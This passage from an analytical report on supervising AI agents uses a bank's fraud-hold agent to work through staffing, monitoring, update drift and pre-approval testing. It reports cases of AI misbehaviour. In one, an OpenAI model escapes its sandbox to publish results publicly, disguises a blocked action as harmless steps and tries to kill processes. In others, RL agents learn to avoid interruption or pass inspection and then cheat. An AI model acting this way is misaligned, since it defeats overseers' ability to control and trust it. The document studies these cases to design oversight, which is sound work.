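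The condition is more useful for a limit on the total loss. The committee's $60,000 limit amounts to 150 wrong releases, so the bank could program a cap of 150 releases awaiting customer confirmation for each type of recipient. Once the cap is reached, the next release has to wait, and the bank can always block it, however slowly its analysts react. But the agent normally releases 40 payments an hour to each type, so customers would have to confirm within 3 hours and 45 minutes on average. If they take a day, ordinary payments will fill the cap in less than four hours. The committee would then have to accept a higher limit or more delayed payments.

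### How many analysts the bank needs

Programmed caps cannot detect whether a particular payment is fraudulent, so the bank still needs people. An analyst with 420 minutes of working time a day, after breaks and meetings, can review 105 payments at four minutes each. Reviewing all 20,000 rulings would take 80,000 minutes, or 191 analysts. Reviewing only 1,000 flagged rulings would take ten analysts. Since analysts have days off, the bank would have to employ around 270 people to review every ruling, or 14 to review the flagged ones.

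These figures are enough for cases that can wait until the end of the day. Urgent alerts are different because they arrive at random, sometimes several together and then none for a while. Suppose that, on average, 12 urgent alerts arrive per hour and each takes four minutes. That is 48 minutes of work per hour, so one analyst seems to be enough.

In fact, the average alert would wait 16 minutes before she opened it. The standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely around their average, gives the mean wait for one analyst as

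(λ/μ) / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of alerts that arrive in an hour and μ is the number she can handle. Here λ is 12 and μ is 15, so the wait is 0.8/3 of an hour. Her spare minutes do not help when no alert has arrived, and she cannot save them for the next rush. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average wait would still be eight.

With two analysts sharing one queue, the average wait falls to about 46 seconds. Both are busy only 23% of the time, and an alert that arrives then waits 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average. Suppose the bank can delay an urgent payment for nine minutes, so a four-minute review must begin within five. One analyst would start too late on about 62% of alerts, compared with 5% for two.

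Each of the two would be idle 60% of the time. They need this idle time to respond quickly, though a manager looking for savings might well regard it as waste. They could use it to read the random sample of unflagged rulings, as long as they can drop that work at once. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes about ten employees.

The bank could also need fewer analysts if its branches shared a queue. If two branches each have one analyst and 12 alerts an hour, the average wait is 16 minutes. If the two analysts share all the alerts, the average wait falls to about seven minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. That is still longer than a five-minute limit allows, and an analyst may know less about the other branch's customers.

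These calculations all assume that alerts arrive independently, which is least likely to be true during a serious fault. If each of the 50 extra wrong releases an hour triggered an alert, two analysts who can together handle 30 alerts an hour would receive 62. The backlog would grow by 32 an hour while they worked through it one case at a time. They would do better to recognise that the alerts have a common cause and suspend the agent for that type of payment. The committee should test staffing against the worst hour it wants the bank to withstand, as well as an average one.

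### Fan-out and merging traffic

Robotics researchers call the number of systems one person can handle "fan-out". A simple estimate uses the share of time each system needs a person. If a robot needs help for one minute in every 20, one person could in theory handle 20 robots.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) estimates how many automated cars one remote overseer could serve by helping them merge onto a highway. A 15-mile trip at 50 miles an hour takes 18 minutes. If each trip includes one merge, and a merge occupies an overseer for 60 seconds, one person could serve 18 cars. Only about a third of the miles Americans drive are on highways, so the figure for cars in general would be roughly three times as high. The paper gives this figure as 52 in its calculation but 66 in its summary of the range.

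This estimate is a ceiling, because it assumes that the merges line up with no gaps or overlaps. A car at the end of a ramp cannot join a queue as a held payment can. Hickert and colleagues therefore calculated the share of merges that begin when every overseer is busy and so go unsupervised. With k overseers, the share is

(a^k / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k / k!),

where a is the average number of merges that need an overseer at any moment. For 18 cars, a is 1. With one overseer, the formula gives one half, so the person who could serve 18 cars on paper would miss every second merge. Keeping the share below one in a thousand takes six overseers, or one for every three cars. For 180 cars it takes 21, or one for about every nine. Large fleets need fewer people per car for the same reason that the bank's branches gain from sharing a queue.

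In the researchers' model, a person takes over only if the merging car and a car on the highway could both reach the merge point within a short time, even if each accelerated as hard as it could, so overseers do not watch every merge. The researchers set this time at five to eight seconds, which is how long people needed to take control of a vehicle safely in an earlier study. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a maximum acceleration of one metre per second squared could cover 272 metres in eight seconds. The test is deliberately cautious and calls an overseer for many merges that would have gone well.

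Cooperation between the cars reduced the number of calls. If an automated car on the highway transmits its planned path, the merging car has to consider only that path rather than everywhere the other car might go. A cooperative car can also slow down to make a gap and hold back the human drivers behind it. When automated cars made up 30% of traffic, a team of overseers could cover 99.9999% of the merges that needed them if the cars cooperated, compared with just over 90% if they did not. As automated cars became more common, the number of overseers needed fell overall with cooperation but kept rising without any communication between cars.

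These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing overseers at work. The model covers single-lane merges in free-flowing traffic and assumes that a remote overseer drives as well as an attentive person in the car. An uncovered merge also does not necessarily lead to a crash. But it seems right that preventing the need for help can achieve more than hiring people to give it. At the bank, asking customers to confirm the first payment to any new recipient might remove more urgent alerts than a third analyst could handle.

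### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo (2026) reported that on 17 February it had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide for its fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Each agent probably covers fewer vehicles on the road, since some of the fleet will be charging or under repair at any given time. The fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time for each ride.

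By contrast, Human Progress (2026) says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. This account is secondhand, and the operators' jobs may differ too much for a direct comparison.

Waymo's remote agents mostly give advice. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Congress it had never driven cars remotely on US roads. It said some American staff could move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour, but had done so only in training. Tesla gives its operators more control, and Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that they may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to ten miles an hour.

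Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* adds that a typical interaction at Waymo lasts a few seconds, and that the car usually solves its problem before the agent answers. This makes a ratio of 43 cars to one agent plausible for answering questions, but it does not show that one person could take over from 43 cars within the five to eight seconds that Hickert and colleagues assumed. An agent who waits for requests will probably also miss a car that makes a dangerous mistake without asking for help.

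It is also hard to judge workload from a ratio without knowing how often the cars request help. Elektroniktidningen reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to tell US Senator Edward Markey how often their remote staff step in. They regard the figure as a trade secret, but an approval body could ask to see it in confidence. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. A safety driver can take over at once, while a remote agent may first have to work out where the car is and what is around it.

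During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, calls for help from Waymo's cars were no longer independent of one another. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that requests to Waymo's remote staff rose so sharply that they overwhelmed the system, and that clusters of its cars stood motionless at intersections. If 1,000 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each request had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents would have needed about seven minutes to answer them all, even though the same team has time to spare on a normal day. Stopping is often a car's safest fallback, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a street that an ambulance needs.

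### Whether software can do the watching

People cannot review every ruling at these speeds, so a bank might add a software monitor that checks each one before the payment leaves. The monitor can check all 20,000 rulings a day without fatigue and pause a suspicious payment in a fraction of a second. Manheim and Homewood note that engineers already rely on automatic controls for processes too fast for human oversight, such as injecting fuel into an engine. But they add that a control can operate without human oversight only if its designers have formally described every scenario in which its limits must apply. Describing every scenario is feasible for a fuel pump but very hard for payment fraud.

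Some useful monitors are very simple. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A program that counted 212 orders entering and thousands leaving could have halted the router within seconds. It would not have needed to track shares or repeated the router's mistake about which orders were complete.

A learned monitor may well share the agent's mistakes, especially if the bank trained both on the same past payments. If neither has seen the fraudsters' new trick, the monitor will approve the same wrong releases. Its accuracy on ordinary payments would not reveal this problem, so the bank needs to measure how often the monitor catches the agent's mistakes.

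Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of payments and the monitor, judging the same payments, is wrong on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05% of payments, or ten a day. More generally, let p and q be the two error rates and r the correlation between the errors. Both are then wrong on a share of payments equal to

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

When the two disagree, the bank sends the payment to an analyst. When both are wrong, they agree, and the error goes through.

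| Correlation | Both wrong | Errors let through a day | Disagreements a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 10 | 1,180 |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 53 | 1,094 |
| 0.2 | 0.48% | 97 | 1,006 |
| 0.3 | 0.70% | 140 | 920 |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, the monitor misses 70% of the agent's errors instead of 5%, although its own accuracy is still 95%. It also disagrees with the agent less often, so a bank would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the agent had improved or that it had bought a better monitor.

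The bank can reduce the correlation between the monitor's errors and the agent's by giving the monitor different information. A customer's confirmation or a simple count of releases is less likely to share the agent's failures than a second network trained on the same files. A monitor from another vendor may not be independent either, because both vendors may have bought the same fraud data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 documents and found only four that clearly showed that whatever checked an agent's work was independent of the agent. The committee should ask the validators to measure how often the monitor misses the agent's mistakes on payments, including those involving kinds of fraud that were in neither program's training data.

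Whether such a monitor counts as supervision depends on what happens after it finds something. It can alert an analyst, or hold a payment until she has had time to look. Manheim and Homewood count anomaly detection as oversight when it alerts a person. If the monitor blocks payments by itself and nobody examines its decisions, the bank has built a larger automatic system, and the committee has to ask who can notice when that system goes wrong. Analysts also remain a large part of the cost. With a correlation of 0.2, the monitor would send them 1,006 disagreements a day, and at four minutes each the bank would still need ten analysts.

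## How supervisability is kept or lost after approval

The committee bases its calculations about staff, recall periods and monitors on the bank as it is on the day of the vote. A year later, the agent may run on a newer model, decide different kinds of payments and be supervised by analysts who have never decided a payment without it. Any of these changes can weaken the bank's ability to catch the agent's failures, and most can happen without anyone asking the committee.

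### What changes after the vote

Some changes are easy to see, such as when the bank retrains the agent, the vendor ships a new version, or an engineer connects the agent to another tool. Each leaves an entry in a change log, and the bank can require a review whenever such an entry appears.

A change in the mix of payments leaves no entry. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 held payments a day go to new business accounts, where the agent is wrong 6% of the time. Of its 200 daily errors, 60 are on these payments and 140 are on the rest. If payments to new business accounts grow to 4,000 a day while the total and both error rates stay the same, the agent will make about 358 errors a day, even though nobody has changed the agent.

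An agent's memory can also make test evidence out of date without anyone noticing, because the software version stays the same. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a military system that keeps a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. The officer who comes on duty inherits the system's observations and inferences, and cannot tell them apart. A fraud-hold agent with a memory might conclude that a travel agency is genuine because three customers confirmed their payments, and still treat this as fact after criminals have taken over the agency's account. The bank could erase the memory every night, but it would then lose the benefit of having one.

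The overseers change too. Suppose a quarter of the analysts leave each year, and their replacements have never decided on payments without the agent. After three years, these replacements make up 58% of the team. If they need eight minutes for a payment that an experienced analyst handles in four, the bank needs 79 analysts instead of 56 to keep up when it switches the agent off. The experienced analysts also get out of practice and become less aware of what the agent is doing. A fallback that worked at approval may therefore fail three years later.

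### When a better version makes the team worse

An update can mislead people who know the old version well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She still trusts it on those patients, so she follows its wrong predictions.

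Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if it never fails in a case where she trusts the system and the old version was right. Let m(x) mean that she trusts the system on case x, and let A(x, h(x)) mean that version h recommends the right action. The new version h₂ is then compatible with what she learned about h₁ if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

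A globally compatible update preserves every correct recommendation the old version made, so it suits any user. Because few real updates do this, the paper also defines a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

To see how updates affect a team, the researchers hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Each worker judged whether 150 objects were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

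After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made mistakes only on a subset of the objects it had misjudged before, such as small blue squares, and these teams did better than before. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly, and these teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

The payments explain how this can happen. A worker who knows all of Marvin's weak spots earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose the new version's errors all fall on objects where she trusts it, and she keeps accepting its recommendations there. Out of 100 objects, she accepts 80 recommendations, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and her average falls to 0.2 cents.

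In the experiment, performance stabilised again as the workers learned the new pattern. But they saw the result of every decision immediately, while the bank's analysts may wait weeks for a customer to complain, so the analysts would probably relearn much more slowly. On the other hand, the researchers had prevented workers from becoming good at the task itself, whereas an experienced analyst may recognise a bad ruling from the payment, whatever she believes about the agent.

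The bank's flags, like a worker's habits, can become outdated when the agent is updated. The agent originally made 200 errors a day, 120 of them among the 1,000 rulings flagged for the analysts. After their review, 146 errors remained. Suppose an update cuts the agent's errors to 160 a day, all in unflagged rulings. The analysts would catch none of them and wrongly overturn about 20 correct rulings, leaving 180 errors a day instead of 146.

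The compatibility score would be high even though all of the new version's errors are new. The old version gets 19,800 rulings right, and the new one gets 19,640 of those right, for a score of 99.2%. For a system that is nearly always right, the committee should ask how many errors are new and which payments they affect.

Updates to less accurate systems can have very low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, loans and deaths in hospital. The second version always performed better, but in one test on hospital deaths its compatibility score was only 0.40. Few banks retrain on 25 times as much data, so their updates are probably more compatible.

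Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they train the new version. Training normally minimises a loss L, which penalises errors. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D repeats the penalty on examples that the old version got right and is zero on the rest. A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and further gains reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted updates to individual users to improve this trade-off. The improvements ranged from about 4% for some groups in one dataset to 60% for another. A bank that did this for its analysts would have to approve several versions of the agent.

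Announcing an update may not be enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which a short update notice helped restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it. Analysts who read that the vendor has fixed the Friday fault may check those payments less carefully, so the notice should also include where the new version is weaker.

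### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

A bank that retrains its agent twice a year can inspect each new version, but some agents learn continuously. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If people interrupt it during this process, it may learn to avoid interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person then shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, the outdoor job is worth 1 without interruptions and 0.5 on average with them. A robot that includes the interruptions in its estimates will therefore stay indoors, although its owner wants it outside.

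They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy π otherwise. The policy π is safely interruptible if, however people choose to interrupt, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In the stronger of their two versions, this means that

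V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞,

where V*ₜ and Vₜ are the future rewards that the best policy and π would collect from the agent's situation at time t if nobody interrupted it again.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, meets this definition. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

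where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every action a′ that the agent could take next, so it makes no difference if a person shut the robot down at that point. The algorithm still values going outside at about 1.

Another algorithm, Sarsa, moves the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next. If half of those actions are shutdowns, the estimate for going outside is about 0.5, and the agent learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, whether or not someone interrupted.

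The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. They also assume that the designers chose the right reward. The button must sometimes fail while the agent learns so that the agent can explore. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the chance of failure at step t is c/ln t, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, the button would still fail about 6% of the time after 7.3 million steps, the number of rulings the fraud-hold agent makes in a year. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

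*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for such agents, attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of a different policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails, because a variant of Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. The difference depends instead on the quantity the algorithm optimises.

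In one experiment, an agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could complete either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating added 1 to each. Before the agent acted on the real task, an overseer ran its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheated there, the overseer aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. The algorithm learned the same behaviour in each of 100 training runs.

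| Algorithm | What the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the variant of Sarsa | To cheat on both tasks and choose the real one, where the overseer stopped it | −3 |
| Standard Sarsa | To choose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | To behave honestly in the simulation and cheat on the real task | 3 |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. Here they produced an agent that passed inspection and then misbehaved, which is the worst result for a bank whose validators test a copy before release. Q-learning earned the least reward, but the overseer could see what was wrong, so Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable.

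Another of their tests shows a drawback of indifference to interruption. An agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored any difference between the actions they chose and the actions that took place. For the same reason, an agent that is indifferent to overrides won't learn from them that its rulings were bad. The bank has to teach it that separately, by lowering the reward for a wrong release.

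Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs apply only to agents that store their estimates in a table, not to large neural networks like the fraud-hold agent. The committee can still ask whether the agent learns from live payments and what happens to overridden rulings in training. If the reward counts completed payments and an override reduces it, the agent could increase its reward by giving doubtful payments scores that nobody flags.

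### Conditions an approval can carry

Freezing the agent would avoid that risk but not the others, so the committee has to write conditions that apply after the vote. For the fraud-hold agent, they might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted scope | Domestic payments of up to $10,000, using only the tools listed in the file |
| Change threshold | A new vote if the agent's rulings drift too far from those of the approved version |
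| Expiry date | Permission ends after six months unless the committee renews it |
| Review of overrides | A monthly report on which rulings analysts overturned and why |
| Suspension trigger | Automatic suspension at a suspected loss of $30,000 from one fault, or when fewer than two analysts are on duty |

Richard and colleagues take the idea of a permitted scope from automated driving, where developers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. They warn that a scope is harder to define when an adversary can adapt to it. Fraudsters who discover the $10,000 limit, for example, may send payments of $9,900.

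To detect drift, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system as approved, and replaying a sample of live cases through it. Suppose the bank replays 1,000 payments a day, and the two copies normally disagree on about two of them by chance. An alarm set to sound at ten disagreements a day would then almost never sound by chance. If the live agent's memory changed its rulings on another 1% of payments, the copies would disagree on an average of 12 a day, and the alarm would have about a 76% chance of sounding on the first day and a 94% chance of sounding by the second.

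The twin shows that the agent has changed, but not whether it has become worse, and it cannot reveal a new kind of fraud that both copies miss. The bank must also keep comparing the agent with the approved version. If it replaced the twin every month with the latest copy, the agent could change 0.1% of its rulings each month and probably not set off the alarm, because the daily count would average at most three. After a year, up to 1.2% of its rulings could differ from those of the approved version, a change that the original twin would almost certainly have revealed. Richard and colleagues say it is still an open question how much change should prompt a new test.

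An expiry date deals with changes that no threshold detects. Richard and colleagues want an approval to limit how long the evidence counts and to assign the remaining uncertainty to a named owner. At the bank, the owner could be the head of the model-risk team, who would have to present new evidence before the six months ran out. The expiry date, like the power to withdraw the agent, has little effect without a working fallback.

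A falling number of overrides is hard to interpret. The analysts who review 1,000 flagged rulings a day overturn about 90 of them. If this drops to 45, the agent may have improved, or the analysts may be reviewing less carefully. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise in both cases, and they recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. Planting errors among the rulings would help distinguish the two explanations, since analysts who still catch them are evidently still reviewing carefully.

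A suspension should be harder to end than to start. An analyst or a programmed limit can stop the agent in seconds, but the committee should decide when to restart it, after someone has explained the fault and tested the repair. Otherwise the head of payments can switch the agent back on the next morning to clear the backlog.

### Permission for changes before they happen

If every update needed a new vote, the bank might leave a known weakness in place for months. The FDA addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans, which Richard and colleagues describe as authorising a limited range of changes in advance. The manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change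 outside the plan generally needs one.

A plan for software that detects eye disease might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera, provided that the new version finds at least as many cases on a fixed test set. That would protect the software's accuracy, but it wouldn't by itself reveal an incompatible update, which can pass the test while making new errors on the kinds of patients for whom doctors have learned to trust the software.

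A bank could write a similar plan and add a test for this. For example, the payments team could install a retrained agent without a vote if, on 20,000 old payments, it made no more errors in total than the approved version and at most 20 errors that the approved version did not make. The team would also have to show the analysts examples of these new errors before the release.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes Reward Reports, a type of document for systems trained by reinforcement learning. A Reward Report records what the designers told the system to optimise, which feedback it learns from, and why they chose the actions and information available to it. It also sets out when the designers must revise the report, for example after an evaluation of the system in use. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks come from how people specify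 the task, so checking outputs afterwards is not enough.

Reward Reports are also meant for systems outside reinforcement learning, and the fraud-hold agent shows why one might be useful. Suppose the bank retrains it on customers' complaints, which reveal wrong releases but seldom settle whether a block was wrong. Retraining would then correct wrong releases but not wrong blocks, so the agent would block more payments with every round. Each update might look like an improvement when measured on the bank's own data. In a Reward Report, the bank would have to state which feedback it uses, so an outside reader could notice that this feedback rarely identifies wrong blocks.

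A committee would use the change control plan to settle whether a particular update may go ahead, and could use the Reward Report to see whether a series of permitted updates is heading in the wrong direction. The FDA's plans have legal effect, while Reward Reports are a proposal that Gilbert and colleagues want regulators to make part of external oversight in safety-critical fields. Neither document is mainly about overseers, so the bank would have to add how many analysts are on duty and what they can still catch.

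### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended and then brought back a general-purpose model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had given the model to a limited number of staff under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

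In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published them on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't get past the restrictions. In another case, it disguised a blocked action by splitting it into steps that each looked acceptable. An overseer approving the steps one at a time would have had little reason to object.

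OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, after finding that models tended to lose them. A new monitor tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

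This is a fairly good example of the conditions at work, since OpenAI limited the scope, watched the system, stopped it and asked for evidence before returning it to use. The evidence is harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no detection rates and a replay of known failures reveals little about new ones. One of the misses it rated low in severity was an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI was the developer, user and approval body, so nobody outside the company had to accept that rating.

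OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious. Since the return, it has also tuned the monitor to interrupt users less often, and it says this has not weakened the safeguards. Fewer false alarms should make users take each alert more seriously. But a monitor that interrupts less may also miss more, so each adjustment needs the same replay test as the first version.

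## How supervisability can be tested before approval

OpenAI ran a test before it gave its staff the model back, but public bodies often adopt a system because a person will oversee it, without testing whether that person can. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that such policies can make matters worse.

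### Green's case against untested oversight

According to Green, governments adopt these policies to get the benefits of algorithms without the harms. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. A requirement that nobody can fulfil leaves the harms in place while making the algorithm look safe. Agencies can then adopt flawed systems without having to defend them, and both agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the results.

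The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong if it means that they always fail, since the people who missed 30% of the rare tools in cluttered images still found the other 70%. But Green's argument depends only on agencies not knowing how well their own overseers do. Those overseers may also have worse conditions than people in a laboratory. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's point that they often work on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

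The fraud-hold agent shows how oversight can get a bad system approved. Suppose the people who rule on held payments today make 180 errors a day and the agent makes 200, so the committee would refuse it. The head of payments then promises that analysts will review the agent's 1,000 most suspicious rulings, which should leave 146 errors, and the committee approves. If the analysts in fact confirm every ruling they see, the bank will make 200 errors a day instead of 180, because the promise of review persuaded the committee to approve the agent.

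Imperfect oversight still catches some failures. Analysts who catch only 20% of the errors in the flagged rulings, and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct ones, reduce total errors from 200 to about 185. Manheim and Homewood, who are fairly pessimistic about oversight, add that even a review that comes too late to prevent a failure can serve as a warning to other firms. These are good reasons for review if the bank was going to use the agent anyway. But if the committee approved the agent only because of the review, its approval raises the bank's errors from the current 180 to about 185.

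Green proposes that an agency should justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it plans. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A bank could adopt the demand for evidence with little change. Public approval suits a bank less well, because publishing an account of its fraud controls would help fraudsters. The risk committee and the bank's examiners would have to review and approve the justification instead.

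### The moral crumple zone

Untested oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but according to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in business, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

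Suppose the bank leaves one analyst on duty at night while the agent makes 833 rulings an hour. A fault costs $200,000 before morning. The records show that she was at her desk, opened three of the bad payments and didn't press the stop button. The bank could easily call this human error, replace her and keep the agent, but the next analyst would face the same impossible job.

A test before launch makes it harder to blame individual analysts for a problem with their working conditions. If four analysts in a row miss a planted fault on the night shift, the committee can identify the shift as the problem before anyone loses money or a job.

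### An assurance case for the fraud-hold agent

Test results need some connection to the decision. Engineers often make the connection with an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues divide into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must hold for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why observations made in a test support a claim about the system in use. A short assurance case for the fraud-hold agent might look like this:

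| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a fault causes up to 50 extra wrong releases an hour, the analysts on duty will stop the agent within three hours, before the loss passes $60,000. |
| Evidence | Over three months, the validators planted 59 such faults at random times. The analysts stopped all of them, the slowest after 2 hours and 40 minutes. |
| Argument | The validators used the approved version of the agent with the normal screens and staffing. The analysts did not know when a fault would come, and many of the planted frauds were of kinds they had never seen. |

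A sceptical committee member should spend most of her time on the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If the bank has cut the night shift from two analysts to one since the test, the evidence is still true but no longer supports the claim. Richard and colleagues are mainly worried about cases like this, where the paperwork looks complete but nobody has examined how the test relates to real use. A bank can also go wrong by collecting thousands of reaction times without deciding how fast a reaction needs to be.

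The claim is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover a larger fault, such as one that causes 200 wrong releases an hour. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers of AI agents can support narrow claims like this one if their methods are mature but can't support a general claim that the system is safe.

### What 240 testing practices leave out

To find out what existing methods can support, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly by American, British and NATO bodies. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these methods rely on. One is supervisability, the assumption that a human operator can act as a control on the system. The researchers looked for ways to support the other seven but did not assess supervisability.

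They give two reasons. Testing supervisability requires experiments with human subjects, and the practices they collected don't include the necessary methods. It also requires a baseline of the system's normal performance, which is hard to establish for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. Hiring people who know how to run such experiments would mostly solve the first problem, and the second is much smaller for a bank that freezes its agent.

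The review covers only public documents, so armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret or never write down. But the gap also exists outside the military. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from aviation, rail and the car industry, lists seven main challenges in certifying learned systems, including robustness and explainability. Human supervision is not one of the seven, although the paper covers systems with a human in the loop.

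### Checklists and experiments

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify compliance with the Act, including assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. That is the right question, but an assessor still needs a way to answer it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to verify, for example, that the overseers have been trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the system accurately.

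Checklists are cheap, but both of the bank's branches could meet every item on this one, even though one took 64 hours to stop the Friday fault. Experiments would reveal the difference, but they cost much more and require skills that few compliance departments have, and their results may not apply to other settings. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after every update or change of staff.

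They suggest using the checklist and adding an experiment wherever it doesn't settle the matter. This seems sensible for the bank. If the agent has no working stop button, the committee can refuse it without paying for an experiment. But even if the agent passes every check, the committee still knows very little about how the analysts will perform.

### Four exercises

The most informative exercise is to plant failures and see whether the analysts find them. Engineers have long tested machines this way and call it fault injection. Richard and colleagues describe two ways to produce realistic faults in the messages between AI agents, and both would work for payments. Testers can alter a correct output, for instance by changing the agent's ruling on a fraud from "block" to "release". They can also replay a real failure, such as the Friday fault. The bank needs a program that stops the planted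 payments at the last moment, so that no money leaves. Testers should plant both single wrong rulings and faults that produce a run of them, since analysts find the two in different ways.

A stop drill tests how quickly the analyst can stop the agent, but not whether she would notice that it had failed. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a tester tells her that the agent has failed and asks her to stop it. The tester then measures the time until no more payments can leave on the agent's approval. The drill may reveal an expired password, a permission that only a manager on holiday can give, or a batch of payments that goes out despite the stop.

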